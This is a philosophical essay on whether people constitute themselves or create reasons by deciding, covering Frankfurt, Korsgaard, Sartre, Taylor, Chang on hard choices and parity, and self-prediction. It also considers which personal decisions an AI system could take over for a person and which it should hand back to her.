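Some philosophers think that if Ana goes to work only because the AI books her taxi, she lacks more than an intention. Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard both hold versions of the constitutive view. Frankfurt thinks people make certain desires their own by deciding to endorse them. Korsgaard thinks that choosing on principle makes people agents, who act rather than merely having things happen in them.

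### Making a desire one's own

Suppose Ana is drawn to medicine because she wants to care for patients and also because she wants to please her father. She is glad of the first desire and a little ashamed of the second. It matters a great deal to her which desire moves her, but choosing medicine would not show which one did.

In 1971 Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their desires. In *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, Levine gives the example of someone who wants a chocolate chip cookie but wishes he didn't. He acts freely if he eats the cookie because he wants it, but his will is free only if he can influence that desire. In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traces this ability to "a sort of division within our minds", which lets people monitor what they think and feel.

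Ana wants her patients' needs to move her, but that is just one more desire. Perhaps she has it only because her school taught her to admire nurses, so we can ask whether it is really her own. A desire about that desire would raise the same question, and so on without end. Frankfurt initially said that a "decisive commitment" ends the series. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Gary Watson's objection that this is just an arbitrary refusal to ask about higher desires.

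Frankfurt replied by comparing a commitment to checking a sum. After adding it up several times, you stop because you judge that another check would give the same answer, so stopping there is not arbitrary. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this comparison does not fit someone whose desires really conflict. She has to embrace one desire, and the rejected one becomes an "outlaw". Ana may still feel the wish to please her father, but she no longer lets it influence what she does.

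Frankfurt's argument can be set out like this:

1. People can have desires, even very strong ones, that they do not stand behind.
2. A further desire cannot by itself make a desire someone's own, because she might not stand behind the further desire either.
3. A decision to embrace one desire and reject its rival is something the person does, so it needs no further endorsement.
4. Therefore, when desires conflict, a person makes one of them her own by deciding.

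The argument works only if a decision is a different kind of thing from a desire, but the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out that Frankfurt never analyses what such a decision is. If it is only a strong desire that overrides the others, the regress starts again.

Frankfurt later relied instead on satisfaction, by which he meant that a person has no urge to change her desires. This fits a mother who loves her child wholeheartedly and never decided to. But it weakens the case that people make themselves who they are by deciding, since a person could become satisfied with a desire without making a decision.

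### Acting as one person

Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, starts by asking what makes a movement someone's action. Hume described reason and passion as separate forces that struggle for control. Korsgaard calls this the "Combat Model" and prefers a "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant. On this model, a city acts when its council passes a law, but not when some of its residents riot. Similarly, a person acts when her desires propose actions and her reason decides between them.

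Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A movement is Ana's action only if it comes from her as a whole, rather than from a force at work in her.
2. If her strongest desire always wins, her movements come from that desire rather than from her as a whole.
3. She is distinct from her strongest desire only if she chooses on a principle that she would also apply when other desires were stronger.
4. Therefore, she makes herself an agent by choosing on principle.

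A follower of Hume would reject the second premise. Perhaps Ana simply is her desires, beliefs and habits, so whatever they normally produce comes from her. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* also calls Korsgaard's idea of unity problematic.

Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-constitution*, makes the bolder claim that only morally good action can unify a person. She then has to explain how anyone can act badly, since a thief seems to act as much as anyone else does. She answers that a bad action is still an action, just as a leaking house is still a house, though each does poorly what it is for. This makes agency a matter of degree, so giving in to one impulse would not stop Ana from being an agent.

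Another puzzle is that if Ana becomes an agent by choosing, it seems that someone must already have been there to choose. Korsgaard replies that living things make themselves all the time. A giraffe keeps itself a giraffe by eating leaves and growing new tissue, and no earlier giraffe directs the process from outside.

Rudy Hiller (2013) argues that Korsgaard confuses personal identity, which makes Ana the same person from one year to the next, with practical identity, which includes the roles and values she lives by. Separating the two makes the puzzle easier, because Ana already exists on Thursday, with a body, memories and habits, and that same person can decide on Friday to be a doctor. But the separation also limits the constitutive view, because her decision shapes what kind of person she is but does not bring her into existence.

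### Can a choice create values from nothing?

Jean-Paul Sartre gave choice a larger role. In a 1945 lecture, he described a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Sartre thought no moral theory could settle the matter. The Christian command to love one's neighbour, for example, does not determine whether the student's mother or his fellow soldiers should come first. The student could not consult the strength of his feelings either, because only staying with his mother would make it true that he loved her enough to stay. Sartre told him that he was free and had to invent his own answer.

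On this theory of "radical choice", as Middelkoop describes it, each person determines the meaning of the world by choosing what to do. The philosopher Charles Taylor objects that such a choice rests on "strong evaluation", a sense that some things are worthier than others, whatever we happen to want. He uses Sartre's own example:

1. If the student's choice created his values, neither his mother nor the war would have a claim on him until he chose.
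2. He could then end his dilemma by declaring that one of them did not matter.
3. He cannot end it so easily, which is why it is a dilemma.
4. Therefore, he had some values before he chose.

Sartre might reply that the student created those claims by earlier choices, such as behaving for years as a devoted son. But Taylor could make the same argument about the earlier choices, and small children do not choose to love their mothers. Taylor seems to be right that people cannot create all their values by choosing. However, his argument does not show that the student's values already favoured one option.

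This leaves room for a middle position, on which deciding makes partly formed values definite. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban clearly covers trucks, but it may be unclear whether it covers bicycles. A judge who allowed trucks would be making a mistake, but a judge could rule either way on bicycles without making one, and the ruling would make the law more definite.

Ana's wish to help people may be like the ban. It clearly gives her more reason to take either of her offers than a job selling cigarettes. But it may not be definite enough to settle whether a doctor who treats pain helps people more than a philosopher who changes how doctors think about it. If she decides that helping, for her, means being with someone who is ill, she makes a value she already had more definite.

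Taylor holds a view of this sort, that when people put a confused sense of what matters into words, they partly shape it. Blattberg, in *What's Wrong with Hypergoods*, complains that Taylor blurs the difference between creating something and interpreting it. The complaint is serious, because people can misinterpret their values but can hardly be mistaken about values they are inventing. One possible answer, drawn from the park ban, is that Ana can be wrong about what her values already settle and has some freedom over the rest. A defender of the evidential view could still insist that her values settle everything and that she just hasn't looked hard enough.

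### What if someone does not care about being an agent?

Korsgaard hopes to show that everyone has to follow certain principles, including moral ones, because nobody can act without them. David Enoch objects with an imaginary being called a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks whatever agency requires. If Korsgaard told a shmagent that its movements were not really actions, the shmagent could reply that it was happy not to act. Similarly, anyone playing chess has to follow its rules, but those rules give them no reason to play chess instead of a similar game with different rules.

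Some philosophers reply that people can stop playing chess but cannot stop being agents, since even deciding to stop would exercise agency. Enoch answers that someone trapped in a game of chess might still have no reason to win. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that his objection has much less force than people think, and that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood what gives the norms of agency their authority.

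*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* grants that there may be no reason to be an agent but argues that this doesn't matter, because the nature of agency could still give agents reasons. Similarly, a father has reasons to feed his child even if he had no reason to become a father. This seems a good answer to the shmagent, although Korsgaard still has to show that the nature of agency does provide such reasons.

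Enoch objects to Korsgaard's account of reasons and morality, so people might make themselves agents by deciding even if he is right. But his objection shows how hard it would be to argue with someone who was content to let an AI run her life. She could agree that she was becoming less of an agent and ask why she should mind.

### Choosing tea

Korsgaard's theory covers every action, including Ana's choice of tea over coffee, but it is hard to believe that ordering tea makes Ana anyone in particular. Korsgaard can reply that Ana at least makes herself the author of that order. That may be true, but being the author of an order is much less than having a character or a set of values.

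Frankfurt's account avoids this problem because it gives deciding a role only when desires conflict. But small choices can also change a person as they add up. Staying an hour late at the hospital one evening doesn't change Ana, but if she does it every evening for ten years, she may become someone who puts work ahead of her friends, without ever deciding to.

### An economic model of choosing an outlook

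Economists usually treat a person's tastes as given. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues instead suppose that people choose the "worldview" by which they judge their experiences. The numbers from a small example in Liu's *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026) can be applied to Ana. Suppose she could also take a part-time job in medical ethics.

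| Ana's outlook | Medicine | Philosophy | Medical ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician's | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| A philosopher's | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of each | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Ana starts with half of each outlook, so today she prefers the ethics job. But she could adopt a physician's outlook, take the hospital job and enjoy it. She judges that future partly by the outlook she would have then and partly by the one she has now. If λ is the weight she puts on her present outlook, the value of converting is

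(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ

If λ is 0.3, converting is worth 0.4, more than the 0 she gets from medical ethics. She will adopt one of the pure outlooks, but the model does not determine which, because the two are equally attractive. If λ is 0.7, converting is worth −0.4, so she will stay in medical ethics for good, even though she could change her outlook without penalty and would be happier if she did.

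Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people who give their present outlook a lot of weight still end up with a pure one. Liu uses examples like this to show that the conjecture is false. But if the two outlooks valued the ethics job even slightly differently, Ana would move towards a pure outlook in every equilibrium of the model, though perhaps only after a very long time.

Bernheim and colleagues also prove, for a simple version of their model with two outlooks and two options, that a temporary ban can have a permanent effect. If Ana knew she would be banned from practising medicine for long enough, she would adopt a philosopher's outlook and keep it after the ban ended.

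These results are theoretical, not findings about real people. They show how someone could choose her preferences without creating values from nothing, since Ana uses her present outlook to help select the next one. This makes the model closer to Taylor than to Sartre. The model also relies on levels of satisfaction that her choices between jobs could never reveal. If a physician's outlook made every job 2 points more satisfying, her ranking of the jobs under that outlook would stay the same, but she would have a stronger reason to adopt it.

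Other economists think that people who seem to be choosing their preferences are often choosing their beliefs about themselves. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel 2025) reviews models in which a person has fixed traits but does not know them well, and acts partly to convince herself that she has the good ones. Ana might take the hospital job to reassure herself that she is caring. Bénabou and Henkel note that people with insecure identities, such as recent converts, are often the most zealous in affirming them. On this account, Ana's decision changes her beliefs about herself but not her traits, much as the evidential view would suggest.

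### What Ana could hand over

In the model of chosen preferences, Ana loses nothing if an AI picks the job she would have picked, because only her experiences and the outlook by which she judges them matter to how well off she is. Choosing her outlook has no value of its own either, so she would be just as well off if an AI could give her the outlook she would have chosen.

On Frankfurt's account, she can delegate any choice on which her desires agree. She could also delegate a conflict that is only about timing, such as whether to see a film tonight or tomorrow. But if the AI accepts the hospital job for her, that does not settle whether she stands behind her wish to care for patients or her wish to please her father. She could still settle that herself after starting work.

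For Korsgaard, a city can hire a contractor and still govern itself. Ana could likewise tell an AI to buy cheap food that involves no cruelty to animals, and the shopping would follow from her principle. If the AI also chose all her principles and she never reviewed them, she would be more like a city ruled by an occupying power.

Sartre said that people who ask for advice have already chosen by picking their adviser, since they usually know roughly what advice they will get. On his view, if Ana asks the AI to decide, she is responsible for the result and would be fooling herself if she said the AI made her a doctor. But if the AI accepts the job without asking her, she has not even chosen to let it decide.

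On the middle position, Ana can safely delegate decisions that her values already settle, such as whether to rent the cheaper of two otherwise identical apartments, but she should keep those that would make her values more definite. These can be hard to recognise in advance. When the hospital asks who will work on Christmas Day, an AI might treat it as a question about her calendar, but answering it could be how Ana works out what she owes her patients and her family.

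## Can commitment give a person reasons in a hard choice?

An AI would have to recognise which decisions Ana needs to make for herself before it could leave them to her. Chang thinks these include hard choices, because in a hard choice a person can create a new reason. Whether Chang is right depends partly on what makes these choices hard.

### Four explanations of why Ana is stuck

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) lists four prominent explanations of hard choices. Chang thinks parity is the only one that makes it wrong to decide by flipping a coin, leaving aside outside considerations such as saving time.

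| Explanation | What is true of the two jobs | Could Ana toss a coin, according to Chang? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they tie, but Ana can't tell which | Yes, because she is choosing between two closed boxes |
| Vagueness | "Better career" is too imprecise to rank them | Yes, because she may make the phrase precise in either direction |
| Incomparability | Nobody can compare them overall | Yes, because reason offers no guidance |
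| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they do not tie | No |

Chang's case of the sorbet and the pie is meant to show that a choice can be hard even for someone who knows everything relevant. A critic might reply that Ana can never know that neither job is better. Chang answers in *Hard Choices* that Ana needs only to be certain enough for the decision at hand. You can keep walking to work if you are fairly sure you turned off the kitchen lights, but you would want to be much surer that you had not left a baby in a parked car. Chang grants that this standard rises with the stakes, so Ana will find it harder to meet when choosing a career than when choosing a dessert.

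Chang uses an example about artists to argue against incomparability, and Laitinen and Sahlgren endorse the argument in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer, so people can compare sculptors with composers, even though it can seem senseless to ask whether Michelangelo or Mozart was more creative. Similarly, Ana can easily rank the philosophy job above a hospital job with no patients and half the pay. This makes it unlikely that medicine and philosophy are too different to compare at all, although comparison might still fail when the two jobs are closely matched.

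Chang also argues that if two options were incomparable, nobody could choose between them for a reason. Joseph Raz disagrees. He thinks that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose it over a banana even when the two are incomparable. Chang replies that if this desire mattered from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it did not, he has changed the question.

That leaves parity. Weights differ only in amount, but Chang thinks values also differ in quality. Two options tie when the difference in value between them is zero, and they are on a par when the difference is more than zero but favours neither. An original but badly developed essay and a solid but unoriginal one might both deserve a B without being equally good.

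### Could vagueness explain the same cases?

Vagueness is the most serious rival to parity, because it also explains why a small improvement leaves Ana undecided. John Broome imagines a line of churches, from very impressive to not impressive at all, and asks which are more impressive than Stonehenge. The answer is clear for churches near either end of the line, but there is no definite answer for some in between.

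We can order versions of the hospital job by salary in the same way. Suppose that on one reasonable way of making "better career" precise, medicine becomes better than philosophy once it pays more than $90,000, and on another, once it pays more than $140,000. At $110,000, medicine is better on the first and philosophy is better on the second. An extra $500 changes neither result, although on both, the hospital job is better with the raise than without it. Many philosophers who hold this view add that a claim is true if and only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. "Medicine is better" is then neither true nor false, but "medicine is better, philosophy is better or they tie" is true, so we don't need a fourth relation to describe Ana's choice.

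*Hard Choices* replies briefly that a hard choice is not a problem about the meaning of words. It also replies that if what Ana should do were indeterminate, she could settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard.

The second reply depends on the intuition that Ana should not toss a coin. Tossing a coin seems fine in Wang's choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, which has the same structure as Ana's. This suggests that tossing a coin seems wrong for Ana because a career is important, and a believer in vagueness can accept that explanation. Laitinen and Sahlgren also consider a simpler response to hard choices, which is to treat both options as good enough and pick one.

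If vagueness is the right explanation, the constitutive view could still be partly right. By deciding, Ana could make her values more definite, as a judge makes the law more definite by ruling on whether a ban on vehicles covers bicycles. But she would not need any special power to create reasons.

### Drifting and committing

Chang calls the reasons that Ana finds in the world, such as the salary, the patients and the intellectual excitement of philosophy, "given" reasons. When the given reasons for two options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can either drift into one without standing behind anything about it, or commit to it.

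Drifting is not irrational, because neither job is worse than the other. Chang suspects that many law students drifted into law. If Ana instead commits to caring for patients, that gives her a second reason for medicine, one that comes from her will. Her given and will-based reasons together may now favour medicine. Another person with the same offers could commit to intellectual excitement and have most reason to choose philosophy. In the talk that Cheng summarises, Chang applies this to love. By committing to Harry, you make him the best person for you to spend your life with, even if he was previously on a par with Tom and Dick.

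Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, views drifting more negatively and mentions the hero of Camus's *The Stranger*, who drifts into murder. But committing murder is not on a par with refraining from it, so the example shows little about people who drift between two decent careers.

On Chang's account, commitments can make a difference only where the given reasons have run out, and they can never reverse a verdict that the given reasons support. The bootstrapping objection is based on the worry that a poisoner could justify his crime by committing himself to it, and this limit prevents that. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, describes a case that the limit does not cover. Jane is torn between banking and painting, and commits to banking because it will let her disappoint poor people who apply for loans. Banking is a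 permissible career, so her nasty reason would tip the balance.

Why believe that people can create reasons at all? Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, grants that such a power seems mysterious. Her argument in *Hard Choices* runs roughly as follows:

1. Committing is not just believing, desiring, intending or planning. It is willing something to be a reason.
2. Anyone who does this presupposes that it can work, much as someone who stipulates what a new word will mean presupposes that she can give it that meaning.
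3. It is implausible that some principle outside the will hands out reasons to people on the condition that they try to create them.
4. Therefore, if commitments change people's reasons, the will itself is the source of the new reasons.

The conclusion is conditional. The argument does not show that commitments succeed, since a person who casts a spell also presupposes that it can work. Chang supports that further claim by appealing to freedom. If all reasons came from outside us, being rational would mean discovering and obeying them, but if they all came from the will, we could give ourselves reasons to maim and murder. Her mixed view avoids both results, which makes it attractive but does not show that it is true.

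### Unmaking a reason

Chang says that a person can undo a commitment "even in the next moment". Schaab thinks this is a problem, because a genuine reason has to be one that a person could wrongly ignore. If Ana commits to her patients on Friday and writes to the university on Monday, it is unclear whether she has acted against her reason or just ended it.

One reply is that Ana can fail to act on a commitment without withdrawing it. Someone committed to learning the piano may skip practice because she is tired and still think she should have practised. Her laziness doesn't undo the commitment, because that would take a change of will. This shows how people can go wrong by not acting on commitments they still have, but Ana would still do nothing wrong if she sincerely changed her mind.

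Chang also points out that commitments have "downstream effects". Once Ana has signed a lease near the hospital and her patients rely on her, those facts are given reasons for her to stay. But she would have the same reasons if she had drifted into medicine and signed the same lease, so they do not show that her commitment supplied any reasons.

Schaab proposes that a person who commits holds herself accountable, and so owes it to herself to follow through. This explains why Ana would be at fault if she gave up without good reason. But people can usually release others from obligations to them, and it is unclear why Ana could not release herself.

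Chang can accept that commitments are easy to undo, because she does not intend them to make people stick to plans. She distinguishes them from resolute choices, which bind a person in the future. Ana would need something more like Bratman's stable intentions to avoid trading her way into a loss.

### Did Ana create a reason or find one?

A defender of the evidential view could say that commitment is a discovery. On this view, when Ana imagines a day on the ward that Thursday night, she finds out that she already cared more about patients than she had realised, even though it feels to her as though she is making this true.

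Chang's own objection to Raz seems to support this. If Ana already cared about patients on Monday, that care was among the reasons that left the two jobs on a par, so appealing to it again on Friday looks like double counting. Chang would answer that one fact can provide two reasons if they have different sources, as when the patients' needs matter both in themselves and because Ana has put her will behind them. This answer makes Chang's view consistent, but it will persuade only those who already accept that the will can be a source of reasons.

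Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, gives an independent argument. Some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street, and others to teach or go scuba diving. These differences seem to express who they are, and Chang doubts that "passive" facts about their psychology and surroundings explain them. But people differ greatly in temperament, talent and upbringing, which could explain a lot of the variation in their reasons.

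The two accounts disagree about whether Ana would have made a mistake by choosing philosophy. She would have if she discovered that medicine suited her better, but not if she created her reason for medicine by committing to it, because she could equally have committed to philosophy. No one can observe which account is right, and a perfect preference model would predict "medicine" either way. It seems likely that people do both and cannot always tell which they are doing.

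### Handing hard choices back to people

Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, objects to Stuart Russell's idea that machines should learn human values by watching human behaviour. She argues that if people create some of what they value, an AI that studies only their past choices will miss some of their values.

Engineers already keep humans "in the loop", for example by requiring a person to launch an autonomous weapon or by letting a person abort its attack. In a passage that Wang quotes, Chang says a machine that recognises a hard choice should also "halt its processing and await human input". Ana's AI could still order her groceries and reject a clearly worse job, but it would leave her to choose between medicine and philosophy.

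In *Ruth Chang*, an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares an AI that decides everything to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. She also argues that an AI distorts the value of options that are on a par when it ranks them, and that doing this at scale amounts to misalignment. Someone who explains hard choices by vagueness rather than parity could still accept the point about parents, since parents can also make a child's vague values definite in their own way.

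Programmers cannot avoid the problem by committing in advance. Laitinen and Sahlgren imagine designers who build a robot that always chooses a particular one of two options on a par. The robot would then see no hard choice between them, but it could face a new one as soon as someone improved the rejected option. The designers may also lack the standing to make the commitment. Only the members of a meeting can make its decisions, and someone who rigs a voting machine has not voted on the citizens' behalf. Similarly, a technology company would not commit Ana to anything by deciding that care matters more than intellectual excitement.

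### Helping someone commit

Villiger discusses a person choosing between medicine and philosophy, and thinks AI can help her commit in two ways. A conversation with a chatbot might prompt her to realise that she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. Or the chatbot might write that a philosopher pursues the truth whether or not it is useful, and she might recognise this as something she wants to stand for.

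In the second case, the words come from the AI. Villiger argues that the commitment is still hers if she recognises a reason in the text and adopts it. If she just asks which job to take and commits to whatever the AI answers, she has not committed in the relevant sense, because nothing she stands for supports the choice. (An AI can serve a drifter perfectly well, by doing the work of a coin.)

This distinction is sensible, since people often adopt reasons they first heard from a friend or read in a novel. It is harder to apply when Ana finds every argument the AI gives her convincing, because she might seem to be adopting its reasons when she is only following its advice.

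### Why later choices do not show what happened

Suppose Ben finds tennis and soccer on a par. Villiger points out that what Ben does next time may not reveal how he made his choice.

| How Ben came to play tennis | What he does next time |
|---|---|
| He always preferred it | Plays tennis |
| The sports were on a par and he committed to tennis | Plays tennis |
| He was indifferent and picked it | May play either |
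| The sports were on a par and he drifted into tennis | May play either |

An AI that sees only Ben's choices could mistake a commitment for a fixed taste and overlook that he could have committed to soccer. Or it could wrongly conclude that he is indifferent and choose for him when he might have wanted to commit.

A more active AI could better avoid the second mistake by testing Ben with small improvements. If he is indifferent, a slightly nicer soccer field should lead him to choose soccer, whereas if the sports are on a par, it may not. The AI still could not tell parity from vagueness or from ignorance. Distinguishing commitment from an old preference is harder. Even if the AI had seen Ben start choosing tennis every time, he might have committed to it or simply come to enjoy it more.

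### Why optimising systems miss hard choices

Goodman argues that more data would not solve the problem, because machine learning systems need an objective function, which gives each result a single number. Any number must be higher than, lower than or equal to another. If a system gives both of Ana's jobs a score of 6 and the extra $500 raises medicine to 6.1, it has to rank medicine above philosophy, even though Ana does not.

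Wang examines another method, Pareto optimisation, which keeps an option unless some alternative is better on one objective and no worse on any other. It would keep both of Ana's jobs, but it would also keep a job selling cigarettes that paid a dollar more than either, which Ana would easily reject. Most trade-offs are easy, so the method cannot tell hard choices from easy ones by finding trade-offs.

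Checking how uncertain a system is doesn't help either. A model may give each job a 50% chance because the jobs are tied or because it lacks information.

Chatbots complicate the argument because they can explain why a choice is hard. Wang regards this as role-play, since a chatbot does not weigh the options as its own. But to return a decision to Ana, an AI only has to label it correctly as a hard choice. Wang accepts that developers could in theory train models to do this, but doubts that they could collect the data, because few people can distinguish a hard choice from indifference or uncertainty. This may be too pessimistic, since Messerli and Reuter's participants gave the pattern of answers that the small-improvement test predicts without needing any philosophical vocabulary. Developers could ask people similar questions, though they would still have to separate hard choices from cases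 where people don't know which option is better.

Wang also sketches a system that might identify hard choices by using several scoring rules with slightly different weights. The system has a preference only if all the rules agree. In this example, one rule gives slightly more weight to caring for people and another to intellectual excitement.

| Job | Score if care counts slightly more | Score if excitement counts slightly more |
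|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Medicine with the extra $500 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Philosophy | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Both rules rank medicine with the extra $500 above medicine without it, but they disagree about whether either version beats philosophy. The system therefore gives the same answers as Ana. Wang has not tested the idea, and matching Ana's answers would not show which explanation of hard choices is correct. Someone who attributes hard choices to vagueness could treat each rule as one way of making "better" precise, while someone who attributes them to ignorance could treat each rule as a guess about Ana's true weights. The correct explanation still matters because the AI should gather more evidence if Ana's weights are merely unknown, but let her decide if the jobs are on a par.

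### When nobody has time to decide

A self-driving car may face many hard trade-offs between speed, comfort and safety in a single trip. Wang points out that handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and put people in danger. An AI could instead pick at random, but that seems inappropriate for some serious choices. It could also resolve the choice by changing its own objectives, as people do when they rethink what matters to them. Wang says that no known technology does this with anything like human autonomy, and that a system capable of it might adopt goals we do not want.

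People can sometimes make one hard choice that covers thousands of later ones. When a donor's liver becomes available in the United States, sending it further can help a sicker patient, but it takes longer to arrive and the risks increase. Researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules for allocating livers, ruled out any that were worse than another rule in some respect and better in none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. A computer can then apply the chosen rule to each liver without anyone having to make a new decision.

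Goodman finds similar choices in the design of hiring software. One definition of fairness requires men and women to have the same chance of a job offer, while another requires the software to ignore sex. If men and women differ on average in their work histories, it may be impossible to meet both requirements. Goodman thinks that some definitions are on a par and that people have to commit to one of them. But a company that commits to one also decides for applicants who had no say, whereas Ana would be committing only herself.

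Chang's proposal therefore suits Ana better than a car. Her choice is rare, it is mostly about her own life, and she has until Friday to make it. But an AI that returned the choice to her could not ensure that she committed to anything, since she might still take the hospital job to please her father.

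## Can a person replace deciding with a prediction of what they will decide?

Suppose the AI leaves the choice to Ana, but tells her on Monday that she will choose medicine. It has predicted hundreds of her choices correctly, so she believes it. The hospital wants to know whether she accepts the job. The forecast does not settle that, even if she hopes to avoid four days of worry by treating it as her answer.

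### Whether she will and whether to

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates the question of whether you will do something from the question of whether to do it. You might predict that you will lose a match because your opponent is better, or you might decide to lose it to save your strength. You expect to lose in both cases, but you base the prediction on evidence about the players and the decision on the advantages of losing.

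Elizabeth Anscombe drew a similar distinction in *Intention* (1957). "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention. Both are about the speaker's future, but the speaker would justify them differently. Hampshire and Hart argued in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958) that a person who has made up her mind can be certain what she will do without relying on evidence about herself.

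Richard Moran adds that people normally answer "What am I going to do?" by looking outward, at what is good or bad about their options. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, illustrate his view with a guest at a bed and breakfast who keeps predicting that he will order toast the next day and then doesn't. The owner finally asks whether he will have toast today, and whether he *expects* to order it. The second question is odd because the guest would normally answer it by deciding whether to have toast.

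Ana's belief that she will choose medicine is based on the AI's track record, which gives her no reason to treat patients. She still has to consider whether to take the job before she can accept it.

Even complete control over a person's brain would not remove the need to decide. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who implant a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. Believing them does not make you walk. If they want you to walk intentionally, and not just to have your legs move, they also have to make you decide to walk.

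### Being certain before deciding

Hieronymi argues, against some philosophers, that a person can be certain what she will do while she is still deciding. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a certain child, and you trust her judgement so completely that you are sure too. You may still not see the reasons for adopting as clearly as she expects you to, so you have not yet decided. You can come to see them without forgetting her prediction, and you will probably just be impressed by how well she knows you.

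The opposing view is appealing partly because the idea that the future is "open" to someone who is deciding is ambiguous. It can mean that the outcome depends on her decision, or that she does not know what the outcome will be. Hieronymi thinks that deciding requires only the first. She describes a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but it would be pointless for the patient to decide whether to develop the disease. In Ana's case, the outcome is certain but depends on what she decides.

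A decision is idle if it makes no difference, but being able to predict a decision doesn't show that it is idle. If Ana stopped thinking about the jobs because the AI had already predicted her choice, she would be ignoring that the prediction is true only because she will think about them and choose.

Someone who says "I'm going to choose medicine anyway" and signs the contract has still made a decision. Sartre called it "bad faith" when people pretend that a prediction has settled a matter they are settling themselves.

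### Odds on one's own choices

In a more technical version of this dispute, decision theorists ask whether Ana can think, while she is still choosing, that there is a 70% chance she will choose medicine. Those who say no accept that other people can assign a probability to her choice, and usually that Ana can do so at other times.

One of them, Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that these probabilities have no role in making a decision. Ana needs to know how likely each job is to make her happy, but not how likely she is to take it. He adds an argument about betting. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Bets on one's own choices do not work like this. Suppose Ana slightly prefers coffee to tea, and would need more than $4 to switch. These numbers come from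 Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*

| Ticket that pays if Ana orders tea | Price | Prize | Profit if she orders tea | Does she buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 | $15 | $5 | Yes, and she orders tea |
| Small | $4 | $6 | $2 | No, and she orders coffee |

Both tickets cost two-thirds of the prize, so anyone betting on a fixed probability would treat them alike, but Ana cares only whether the profit is enough to make her order tea.

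Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, offers another argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Ana prefers the hospital job to a job selling cigarettes. She should be willing to pay as much as $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if she takes the hospital job, because she can take it and get her money back.
2. If her bets reveal her probabilities, she must be certain that she will take the hospital job.
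3. Selling cigarettes is then no longer a real possibility for her, so it is not one of her options.
4. A theory of rational choice would therefore have nothing to rule out, since only the best options would count as options at all.

Levi concludes that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. He says only that these probabilities could not guide the choice, not that having them would be contradictory.

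Rabinowicz replies that Ana may be willing to buy the ticket and take the job together without being willing to buy the ticket alone. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but she should not accelerate if she has any doubt that she will change lanes. Levi answers that if Ana controls both the ticket purchase and the job, she has no such doubt about taking the job, and if she doesn't control the job, she is not deciding about it.

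Rabinowicz argues more convincingly that these arguments show only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of probability. Offering Ana $5 to order tea makes her more likely to order it, just as a hot thermometer warms the water it is meant to measure. There may still have been a probability before the offer. He also thinks such probabilities can be useful. If Ana is very unlikely to choose some unattractive job, she can save time by not thinking about it much.

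Alan Hájek makes the fullest case against Spohn and Levi in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Suppose Ana reads a file about an unnamed person with two job offers and concludes that there is a 70% chance the person will choose medicine. She then discovers that the file is about her. Hájek finds it odd to suppose that she can no longer assign a probability to that choice, especially since she knows more about herself than any onlooker does. The same restriction would also affect predictions about events that depend on the choice. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. If he could not assign a probability to picking Iraq, he could not assign one to her worrying either.

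Liu and Price think such gaps are harmless. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now considering new evidence. A constable who reported that she is 75% confident would be misleading us, because she is between opinions. Ana is likewise between opinions about her own future. Liu and Price accept that Ana could keep the old figure in mind, or in her phone, and that someone might still call it her probability. They similarly argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that part of the dispute is only about whether to call intentions beliefs.

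Hájek seems to be right that Ana need not forget or disbelieve the AI's forecast. But this does not help someone who wants to use the forecast instead of deciding, as even some of Levi's critics agree. James Joyce, who thinks people can have beliefs about what they are about to do, says it is "always fallacious" to reason that you should do something because you are likely to do it.

### Using a forecast as an excuse

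Forecasts about oneself can still be relevant to a decision. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. The other will train reliably but has to win a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner can decide to keep training, while the second cannot decide to win the lottery. If the first runner thinks she can only wait and see whether she trains, she is mistaken about what is up to her and may cause her own failure.

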